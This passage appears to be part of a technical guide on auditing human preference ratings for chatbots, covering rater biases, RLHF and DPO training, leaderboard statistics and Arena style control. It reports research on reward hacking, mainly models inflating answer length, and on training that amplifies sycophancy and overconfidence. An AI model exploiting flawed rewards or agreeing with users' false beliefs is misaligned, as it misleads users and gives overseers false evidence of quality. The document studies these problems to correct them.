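Models that scored well on one quality tended to score well on all of them, but the effect was still 0.29 points after the researchers removed this general impression of quality. An auditor who finds that raters ignore something they claim to value should first check whether the measure captures it.

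The survey had no question about length, but participants often mentioned it in their comments. A program found requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24 per cent of participants and requests for shorter ones from 7 per cent. For each participant, the researchers took the share of the participant's other conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in this figure was associated with a weight for length that was 0.78 points lower, or 0.68 points lower when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations.

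The program found only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder would have found, and about a quarter of its flags were mistakes. Even so, the requests provided information about length that the participants' relative priorities did not. A team that wants to know whether its users like short answers should ask them that directly. PRISM can't show whether a direct question works better than a general one about concise writing, because the survey included neither question.

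Estimating weights for individual raters is much harder. Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but they had a median of only six conversations each, too few to measure one person's preference reliably. A general formula correctly predicted which answer a participant rated higher in 65.8 per cent of pairs. Adding personal information improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while replacing the formula with a more flexible model improved it by 1.11 points.

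### Finding features nobody listed

A list made in advance contains only the features that the auditor thought of. The method from Movva and colleagues finds features in the data itself, in three steps:

1. A program converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe the result with 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
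2. An LLM reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the answers, such as "uses emojis". Another LLM applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the labels don't match its values.
3. A regression estimates how each remaining feature is related to the verdicts, with the difference in word count held constant.

The first two steps don't use verdicts, so a team can run them before paying any raters and generate new answers if the pairs don't differ in the ways it wants to study.

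The researchers analysed seven datasets, including Arena votes, PRISM, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows some features from five of these datasets. The last column gives the change in an answer's predicted win rate when the answer has more of the feature than its rival, compared with when it has less.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
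|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
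| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

A change of −31 points means that a refusal would win roughly 35 per cent of comparisons with a non-refusal of the same length, and the non-refusal would win roughly 65 per cent.

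Accuracy is missing from the table because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming. Correctness may largely determine the verdicts on such questions, and the numbers that represent an answer's meaning probably don't capture correctness. The results therefore don't show how much these raters value accuracy. The −14 for uncertainty in HH-RLHF also doesn't show that raters punish honest doubt about a fact, because the same feature includes answers that dodge the question.

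The examples suggest that the Community Alignment raters disliked the topic of sustainability because it had little to do with the prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to penalise sustainability in general, even when a user asks how to heat a house with less energy.

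An average weight can also hide a minority of raters with the opposite preference. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points, yet the researchers estimate that 18 per cent of raters preferred paragraphs. Raters were more divided over this feature than over any other the researchers examined in that dataset.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

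The autoencoder learns different features from each dataset, so the datasets are hard to compare directly. Movva and colleagues therefore chose twelve general features and used an LLM judge to label them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate in Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, which was the feature PRISM participants disliked most. Reddit users liked a critical stance that stressed harms and drawbacks, while Community Alignment raters did not.

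Differences in setting may explain many of these reversals. The Reddit ratings are upvotes on comments, and people who browse a forum may want entertainment. PRISM encouraged its participants to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke can ruin an answer.

Developers often combine several preference datasets for training, which can hide conflicts between them. If responses with jokes win 60 per cent of comparisons against responses without them in one dataset, and 40 per cent in another of the same size, they win 50 per cent in the mixture. An audit of the mixture would show no preference either way. Each dataset therefore needs its own audit before developers combine them.

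### Relabelling the Arena votes

Arena voters penalized refusals partly because they preferred unsafe answers. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a harmful request and the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

Movva and colleagues reversed the verdicts in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the altered data. On the safety section of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models where guessing would score 25 per cent, the model's accuracy rose from 8.9 per cent with the original votes to 46.2 per cent after 1,000 reversals. Its results on other sections, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed about the same.

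The researchers changed the verdicts but kept the prompts and answers the same, so this experiment gives stronger evidence of cause than a regression. It shows that a small group of votes had caused the reward model to score unsafe answers higher than safe ones. It doesn't show why people voted that way, and some may have been testing what the chatbots would agree to do.

The reversals also affected the ranking of chatbots, moving the recalculated Elo scores of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. The altered data no longer record what voters chose, so anyone who corrects verdicts this way should keep the originals and state which verdicts they changed and why.

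### The reasons raters give

Raters' written reasons can also show what they value. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues searched the raters' short justifications for words associated with five qualities. For example, "accurate" and "missing" counted towards correctness, and "clear", "relevant" and "repetitive" counted towards coherence. The table shows the share of justifications with at least one such word.

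| Quality | All | General | Science and mathematics | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.5% | 50.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% | 39.1% |
| Correctness | 49.4% | 49.4% | 62.4% | 55.1% | 41.9% |
| Verbosity | 31.2% | 31.3% | 33.5% | 38.0% | 21.7% |
| Helpfulness | 16.5% | 17.2% | 17.7% | 19.6% | 10.5% |
| Complexity | 9.2% | 8.6% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 6.0% |

Raters who write more have more chances to use one of the words. The multilingual justifications averaged 144 characters, compared with 215 overall, which helps explain their low figures. In the earlier HelpSteer2, where justifications averaged 483 characters, 67.7 per cent mentioned correctness. But the general and scientific justifications were almost the same length, so the higher figure for correctness in science and mathematics probably reflects a real difference in what raters considered.

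Instructions also influence the reasons raters give. The guidelines for code told raters to check whether a program had enough explanatory comments, which probably explains why they mentioned length more often when judging code. All the raters' guidelines put correctness above length, and some raters may have justified their choices in the guidelines' terms.

A reason such as "more accurate" shows what the rater believed, but the answer's style may have influenced that belief. In PRISM, people's reasons were closely related to their ratings of the answer on the same quality, and only weakly related to any text feature. Participants also found longer answers more factual, so someone could sincerely report choosing an answer for its accuracy when its length had made it seem accurate. A project can test for this by fact-checking a sample of pairs whose reasons mention correctness.

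### When single features look weak

Some audits find almost no preference for style. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 response pairs. The chosen responses averaged only 2.87 words longer than the rejected ones. Being chosen had a correlation of 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with polite phrases.

A small average difference in length between winning and losing answers doesn't necessarily mean that raters' preference for longer answers is weak. If the answers in every pair differed by 10 words, an average difference of 2.87 words would mean that the longer one won 64 per cent of the time. If they differed by 50 words, it would mean that the longer one won 53 per cent of the time. Most pairs in HH-RLHF differed little in length, so raters had few chances to show a strong preference. PRISM participants compared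 answers from up to four models at once. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a standard difference in length instead of the average difference between winners and losers.

Crude measurement may have hidden other preferences. Oprea and Bâra counted refusals in 72 to 73 per cent of both chosen and rejected answers and concluded that refusing made little difference. But a detector that flags almost three-quarters of all answers is probably counting many that aren't refusals. HH-RLHF stores each answer with the preceding conversation, so if the measures included this shared text, the two answers would have looked more alike than they were.

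A feature can also strongly affect individual verdicts but have no average effect. Suppose refusals win 80 per cent of comparisons when the request is harmful and 20 per cent when it is harmless, and both kinds of request are equally common. Refusals then win 50 per cent overall and appear irrelevant, but a model that accounts for whether the request is harmful can predict 80 per cent of the verdicts.

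This may be why features that looked weak on their own still improved predictions. Oprea and Bâra gave ten language models that were predicting the verdicts four extra features: length, toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt. The best model's score rose from 0.74 to 0.84, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Added one at a time, the features raised the score by 0.03, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.05. Those gains add up to 0.16, more than the 0.10 gained from using all four together, so the features seem to have overlapped. Oprea and Bâra attribute the gain to interactions between features, but any important interactions were probably with the text the model was already reading.

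Even a complete list of features couldn't predict every verdict, because raters are inconsistent. The participants who repeated their judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched their own earlier choices only 68 per cent of the time. If a rater has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the favoured answer each time, two independent judgments agree

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

of the time. A perfect audit of those raters could therefore predict at most about 80 per cent of their choices, and fewer if they were firm about some pairs and undecided about others. Before searching for a missing feature, a project should ask some of its raters to repeat a few judgments, so that it knows how much there is left to explain.

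## Training a model on the ratings

Developers can use the ratings to train a chatbot to produce more of what raters chose, including wrong answers whose errors the raters missed. Training can also exaggerate raters' preferences, so the chatbot may routinely give long or confident answers even if raters only slightly preferred them.

### From verdicts to behaviour

In standard RLHF, developers first train the reward model to reduce the penalty introduced earlier. As a formula, this penalty, or loss, is

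loss = −log sigmoid(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and the loss grows as the scores contradict the raters more strongly.

Developers then train the chatbot to maximise

average score − β × drift

Drift measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of its starting version, and β sets how heavily training penalizes drift. When β is small, training can change the chatbot a great deal for a small gain in score.

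Developers can also train the chatbot on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the ideal result of RLHF:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score / β)

Solving this for the score gives

score = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

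The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels out. The loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) then needs only the chatbot's own probabilities:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × log(new / starting probability of chosen answer) − β × log(new / starting probability of rejected answer))

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The difference inside the sigmoid is then 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the changes are largest for pairs that the chatbot still orders wrongly.

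Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as RLHF for summarising, dialogue and controlling sentiment, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is simpler, but it trains models on the same ratings, including the raters' mistakes.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose a chatbot pads half its answers, the padded and plain answers are equally good, and raters choose the padded one 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, padding is then worth about 0.4 points. The formula for the ideal result of RLHF shows how often the trained chatbot would pad its answers:

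| β | Padded answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

At a β of 1, the chatbot matches the raters' proportions, but developers often use much smaller values, such as the 0.04 and 0.02 used in two of the experiments described below. Real training does not fully reach the ideal result, so the figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

Selecting answers by score has a similar effect. Some systems use a method called best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If padding always adds a little to the score and the answers don't differ otherwise, a plain answer is kept only when every candidate is plain. With four candidates, each with a 50 per cent chance of being plain, that happens about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴).

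Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, modeled mathematically how training changes a chatbot's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. Training can amplify only what a chatbot already does some of the time, and a given difference in reward has the largest effect when the chatbot is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them.

The researchers also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Best-of-N selection made the chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

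Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer the answer that agrees with it.

### Longer answers

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, describes writing style, particularly length, as what they exploit most often. The classic evidence, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which applied RLHF to 7-billion-parameter Llama models using three preference datasets.

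| Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Score gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human raters) | 55.7% | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange (upvotes) | 59.6% | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (synthetic) | 63.1% | 59, 94 | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, the scores of these answers barely rose, so nearly all of the improvement came from writing longer answers. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the length limit, so they had less room to get longer.

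WebGPT's raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward models learned little from most pairs of answers. Their most confident predictions, including many that were wrong, tended to follow length.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting chatbot beat the pre-RLHF version in 56 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent for ordinary RLHF. The results for the other two datasets were just as close. The judges were LLMs imitating human raters, and they may have favoured length themselves. But length alone can't explain the whole result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model won only 48 per cent of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained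 chatbot's.

Developers now expect answers to get longer during training, and they correct for it. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard RLHF doubled the average answer of a Qwen model from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. Rescaling the rewards to account for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on the same test rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

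NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* compares the length of each answer with that of other answers to the same prompt, and gives a bonus for brevity only to answers that are already good. This reduced verbosity by 30 per cent without loss of accuracy. Most of the added length had been in the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't read, so raters' preference for long answers was not the main cause. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB*, published in November 2026, final answers also grew longer during training. The developers increased the length penalties, and found that alternately tightening and loosening them improved accuracy while keeping answers shorter.

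Length corrections counter raters' habit of rewarding longer answers, but they don't help raters notice errors, and they can go too far. *One Bias After Another* found that several newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, penalise length so strongly that they can score a concise wrong answer above a correct one.

A correction can also move the problem elsewhere. For *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell as the answer grew:

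reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |

RLHF without the length penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage, possibly by discouraging hedges, which add words. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only that would have thought the correction had worked.

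The researchers prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction removes a bias or moves it to another feature. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to show which had happened. To get that evidence, a developer has to optimise against the corrected reward and then measure length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.

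### Flattery, vagueness, jargon and lists

Length was one of five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied. For the other four, they also made pairs by having GPT-4o add the feature to an answer and then remove it. For flattery they used prompts that expressed an opinion, such as one calling modern art lazy. For vagueness they used research questions about language technology, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four open reward models.

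The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs on average. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed on over 50 per cent, which is worse than chance. They preferred lists 89.5 per cent of the time, but people liked lists too, and disagreement was lowest for this feature.

The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority of raters in about 40 per cent of pairs. Part of this disagreement is probably chance, because people were split almost evenly on flattery and a majority of three raters is a noisy measure when opinion is divided. LLM judges had a clearer bias towards flattery, choosing it roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

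All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one answer used a list, raters chose that answer 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. Jargon may accompany real expertise in ordinary data, so raters could have had good reasons for those choices. A reward model that learned to favour jargon itself would misjudge pairs like Bharadwaj and colleagues', where the jargon adds nothing.

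To correct this, the researchers added counterfactual training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer. This method leaves existing verdicts unchanged, unlike that of Movva and colleagues, who reversed verdicts in the Arena data.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
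|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The method worked where the reward models had favoured a feature much more than people did. Where the two had been close, as with lists and flattery, the extra training overcorrected. A developer should therefore measure people's preferences for each feature before adding training pairs.

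Counterfactual pairs can weaken an accidental link between a feature and raters' choices, but they keep the original verdicts, including any in which raters chose a wrong answer. The new rejected answer was also already the worse one before the feature was added, so a reward model can sometimes order the new pair correctly without learning anything about that feature.

### Overconfidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on two copies of the same answer. They added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with high confidence, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer.

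The researchers also asked chatbots to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. The chatbots gave a range of scores before RLHF or DPO and mostly high scores afterwards.

Leng and colleagues' results are mixed, although they conclude that RLHF worsens calibration. For their Llama model, calibration error was lower after ordinary RLHF in 9 of 12 comparisons, partly because accuracy had improved. For their Mistral model, it changed little in most comparisons. Calibration worsened most clearly when the Llama model had to state its confidence during training, which let the reward model directly reward high confidence scores. Calibration error was then higher than after ordinary RLHF in 9 of the 12 comparisons. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it rose from 42.5 to 54.8 percentage points.

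They tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence after answers that raters chose and low confidence after answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each score during training:

adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

The score in this formula is for the answer without its confidence statement. An answer that states 90 per cent confidence gains 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 points if it scores 1 point above average, and loses 0.8 if it scores 1 point below. On common-sense questions that the Llama model answered directly, ordinary RLHF left a calibration error of 17.3 points. The retrained reward model reduced the error to 12.1 points and the adjusted score reduced it to 4.6, while accuracy stayed about the same. On TruthfulQA the error was still at least 34.9 points.

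Both remedies reduce the unearned advantage that answers gain by sounding sure. But they use the raters' preference, or a high score, as evidence that confidence is justified. If raters prefer a wrong answer, the chatbot learns to give that answer confidently.

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether rewarding sycophancy also damages calibration. Sahoo trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions with a planted wrong answer. The model gained a point for agreeing with that answer, lost one for contradicting it, and earned up to half a point for confident wording.

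| Version | Calibration error on 1,000 test questions |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.7 points |
| Trained on correct answers | 9.9 points |
| Rewarded for sycophancy | 10.3 points |

The differences between the sycophantic version and the other two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 and 0.41), so the experiment did not find the collapse named in the paper's title. It also doesn't show that sycophancy training is harmless. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and 750 training steps may not have changed it much. Sahoo measured the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options, which could have stayed the same even if the model started to sound more certain.

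### Separate rewards and rubrics

The remedies described so far correct a single score that combines everything raters liked. Developers can instead score each criterion separately and decide how to combine the scores, as Meta did with helpfulness and safety for Llama 2. A pleasant tone then can't make up for a dangerous answer unless the developer allows it. This works only if raters judge the criteria separately, and the close match between HelpSteer2's ratings for correctness and overall quality suggests that they may not.

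A penalty can target one fault without new ratings. Shapira and colleagues subtract points when an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the chatbot more sycophantic. They did not train a chatbot with it, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty counteracts raters' preference for agreement, but someone or something still has to recognise that the belief is false.

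Rubrics go further and replace the overall impression with a list of checks. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an LLM write between 7 and 20 checks for each medical or scientific prompt, based on a reference answer. A second LLM then graded the chatbot's answers. In the simplest version,

reward = total weight of the checks passed / total weight of all checks

Essential checks had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and checks for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. For the earlier question about planets without moons, a rubric might treat the right number and the right names as two essential checks and the absence of padding as an optional one. The padded correct answer would earn 2 / 2.3 = 0.87, and the short wrong one 0.3 / 2.3 = 0.13.

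Training with rubrics improved results by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with training on an LLM's overall scores from 1 to 10. The best version gave the judge the rubric and asked for one overall score, rather than adding up weights. Using the same general checks for every prompt worked less well because they missed what each prompt needed.

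A further test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts helps explain the gain:

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a good answer to compare with produced most of the improvement, and turning that answer into a rubric added about 4 points. The same small LLM graded the answers in training and in the HealthBench tests, which may have inflated the results. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with scores from an LLM, so these experiments don't show how rubrics compare with a reward model trained on human ratings.

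A rubric helps graders avoid judging by general impression and forgetting a requirement. But it doesn't cover faults that nobody listed, and if the reference answer contains an error, the chatbot can earn points for repeating it.

### Automatic checks and confidence rewards

An automatic check is a rubric with a single item that a program can verify, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right. It removes the problem of raters missing errors in the part of the answer it covers. It doesn't measure tone, padding or whether a correct solution suits a beginner. It also encourages guessing, as ordinary exam marking does.

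*Beyond Binary Rewards* therefore adds a penalty for misplaced confidence. The chatbot gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. With a stated confidence of 0.9, the rewards are:

Right answer: 1 − (0.9 − 1)² = 0.99

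Wrong answer: 0 − (0.9 − 0)² = −0.81

Suppose the chatbot has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 0.9, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. If it states 0.6, the reward is 0.84 for a right answer and −0.36 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is 0.36, the highest possible. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence doesn't help the chatbot either, because the reward for that is zero.

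The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other questions | Accuracy, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 points | 40 points | 39.7% |
| Correctness only | 37 points | 46 points | 63.0% |
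| Correctness and confidence | 3 points | 21 points | 62.1% |

Rewarding correctness alone improved calibration on the kind of question used in training but worsened it on other kinds. Automatic checks can therefore cause overconfidence even without human raters. The confidence reward improved calibration on both kinds of question, with almost no loss of accuracy. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) builds on the same reward.

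This method addresses raters' dislike of hedges because it rewards justified doubt. But like Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong guesses, it fails when the grader misses an error. The confident wrong answer above would then earn 0.99 instead of −0.81. Wen and colleagues showed that training can make wrong answers more convincing to raters, and a confidence reward based on careless ratings could worsen this problem. The chatbot also learns to state its confidence as a number, so developers would have to check separately that its ordinary wording is as well calibrated.

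### How much training still relies on human preferences

Published training recipes now usually combine several kinds of reward. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* mixes RLHF with automatically checked tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses RLHF as one of several stages. That stage made answers less wordy and repetitive but lowered the model's score on IFEval, the test of countable instructions. The developers attribute the drop partly to a conflict between what people like and what the instructions strictly require. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that got better results by combining automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones than by using either alone.

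Human preferences matter least where programs can check the result and most in open-ended conversation, but companies disclose too little for outsiders to estimate how much they contribute overall. Replacing raters with an LLM judge doesn't remove human preferences if the judge learned from human ratings. The withdrawn GPT-4o update, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, suggests that ratings may do harm even when they are one training signal among many.

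## Ranking chatbots by human votes

Journalists and developers cite public leaderboards as evidence of which chatbot is best, and some developers use them to choose which version of a model to release. A leaderboard built on human votes reflects the voters' weaknesses, such as missing errors and preferring long answers. Developers can also influence the rankings by choosing which models to enter.

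### From votes to a leaderboard

Counting wins would favour chatbots that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving a higher score to a chatbot that wins half its comparisons against strong opponents than to one that wins half against weak ones. It can also rank two chatbots that have never been compared directly, using their results against shared opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works only if chains of comparisons connect all the chatbots and the selection of comparisons is unbiased. The model also assumes that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

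Arena originally used Elo ratings, which change after every comparison. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Elo rankings depended heavily on settings that someone has to choose. The Bradley-Terry model has no such settings.

Arena still reports its scores on an Elo-like scale, where a difference of 1 in the Bradley-Terry formula equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points.

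| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated chatbot |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

Small gaps can therefore separate several places on a leaderboard. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the code behind the rankings, includes an example based on votes released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1124 points and o3 fourth with 1079, so voters would prefer Gemini to o3 only about 56 per cent of the time. A version of ChatGPT-4o came fifth with 1078. Its score and o3's each had a margin of error of about 7 points, so the one-point gap doesn't show which of the two voters prefer.

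Arena discards some votes before calculating the scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in July 2025 one filter removed about 10 per cent of votes because too many people had entered the same prompts. Another removed less than 4 per cent because the prompts tried to make a model reveal its identity. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

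In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula so that neither would raise a model's score.

### Style control

Arena uses the same technique to adjust for style. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added terms for differences in length, lists, headings and bold text to the formula, much as SEAL Showdown later did. LMSYS first divides each difference by the total for both answers. For length, this gives

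relative difference = (length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

A gap of 20 tokens gives a relative difference of 20 / 1,020 = 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 20 / 60 = 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescales these figures so that the coefficients for different features are comparable.

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
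| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If two chatbots are otherwise evenly matched, an answer that is one standard deviation longer in relative terms wins 56 per cent of comparisons (sigmoid(0.249)). This adds 0.249 × 174 = 43 points, about the gap between first and fourth place in the 2025 example. The same increase in bold text adds only 3 points. The coefficient for lists fell by almost three-quarters when LMSYS included length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

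These historical results changed the ranks of several models that were current at the time. "Hard prompts" is a separate ranking based on more demanding requests.

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16, 10 | 14, 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6, 6 | 4, 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6, 11 | 4, 11 |
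| Grok-2-mini | 6, 18 | 5, 13 |

Users had wondered why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Style explained part of this, since adjusting for it dropped the two "mini" models well below most of the larger ones.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, and it has also experimented with controlling for sentiment. The style-controlled version seems to be the default for ordinary chat, but in August 2025 Arena switched the search ranking to the formula without style control because style affected votes on search answers differently.

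### Whether style should count

The case for removing the effect of style from the ranking is that a chatbot shouldn't rise by adding headings and extra paragraphs to the same content. Users can also change a chatbot's style by asking, for example, for shorter answers, but they can't make it more accurate that way.

On the other hand, a clear list may serve readers better than a dense paragraph with the same facts. LMArena itself describes tone and formatting, like helpfulness, as part of preference. An adjusted ranking estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting, but users receive the answers in their original form.

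Controlling for length can also remove credit for real quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better. The regression doesn't distinguish these steps from padding, so it treats all extra length the same.

Suppose one standard deviation of extra length adds 86 points to a model's score when it consists of useful steps and none when it is padding, and long answers are split evenly between the two. The formula might then estimate that the extra length adds about 43 points. A model that adds useful steps would lose half its lead over an equally accurate but terser model. A model that pads would fall 43 points behind the terser model, although voters rated the two equally.

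LMSYS acknowledged this weakness and hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Without such trials, the two rankings are best read together. If a model ranks high in both, its position doesn't depend on how Arena treats style. If it ranks high only in the unadjusted list, reading a sample of its answers would show what the extra length contains.

### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

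In April 2025, a version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in voting on Arena. That version was different from the one Meta released to the public, according to Wikiwand's *Arena (AI platform)*, and Arena changed its policies in response. Arena's July 2025 data still included the tested version, labelled "experimental", six points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared the same month and described a wider problem. Singh and colleagues examined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models on Arena before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard. Google had tested 10. Developers could see how each variant performed, but only the released variant's score was public.

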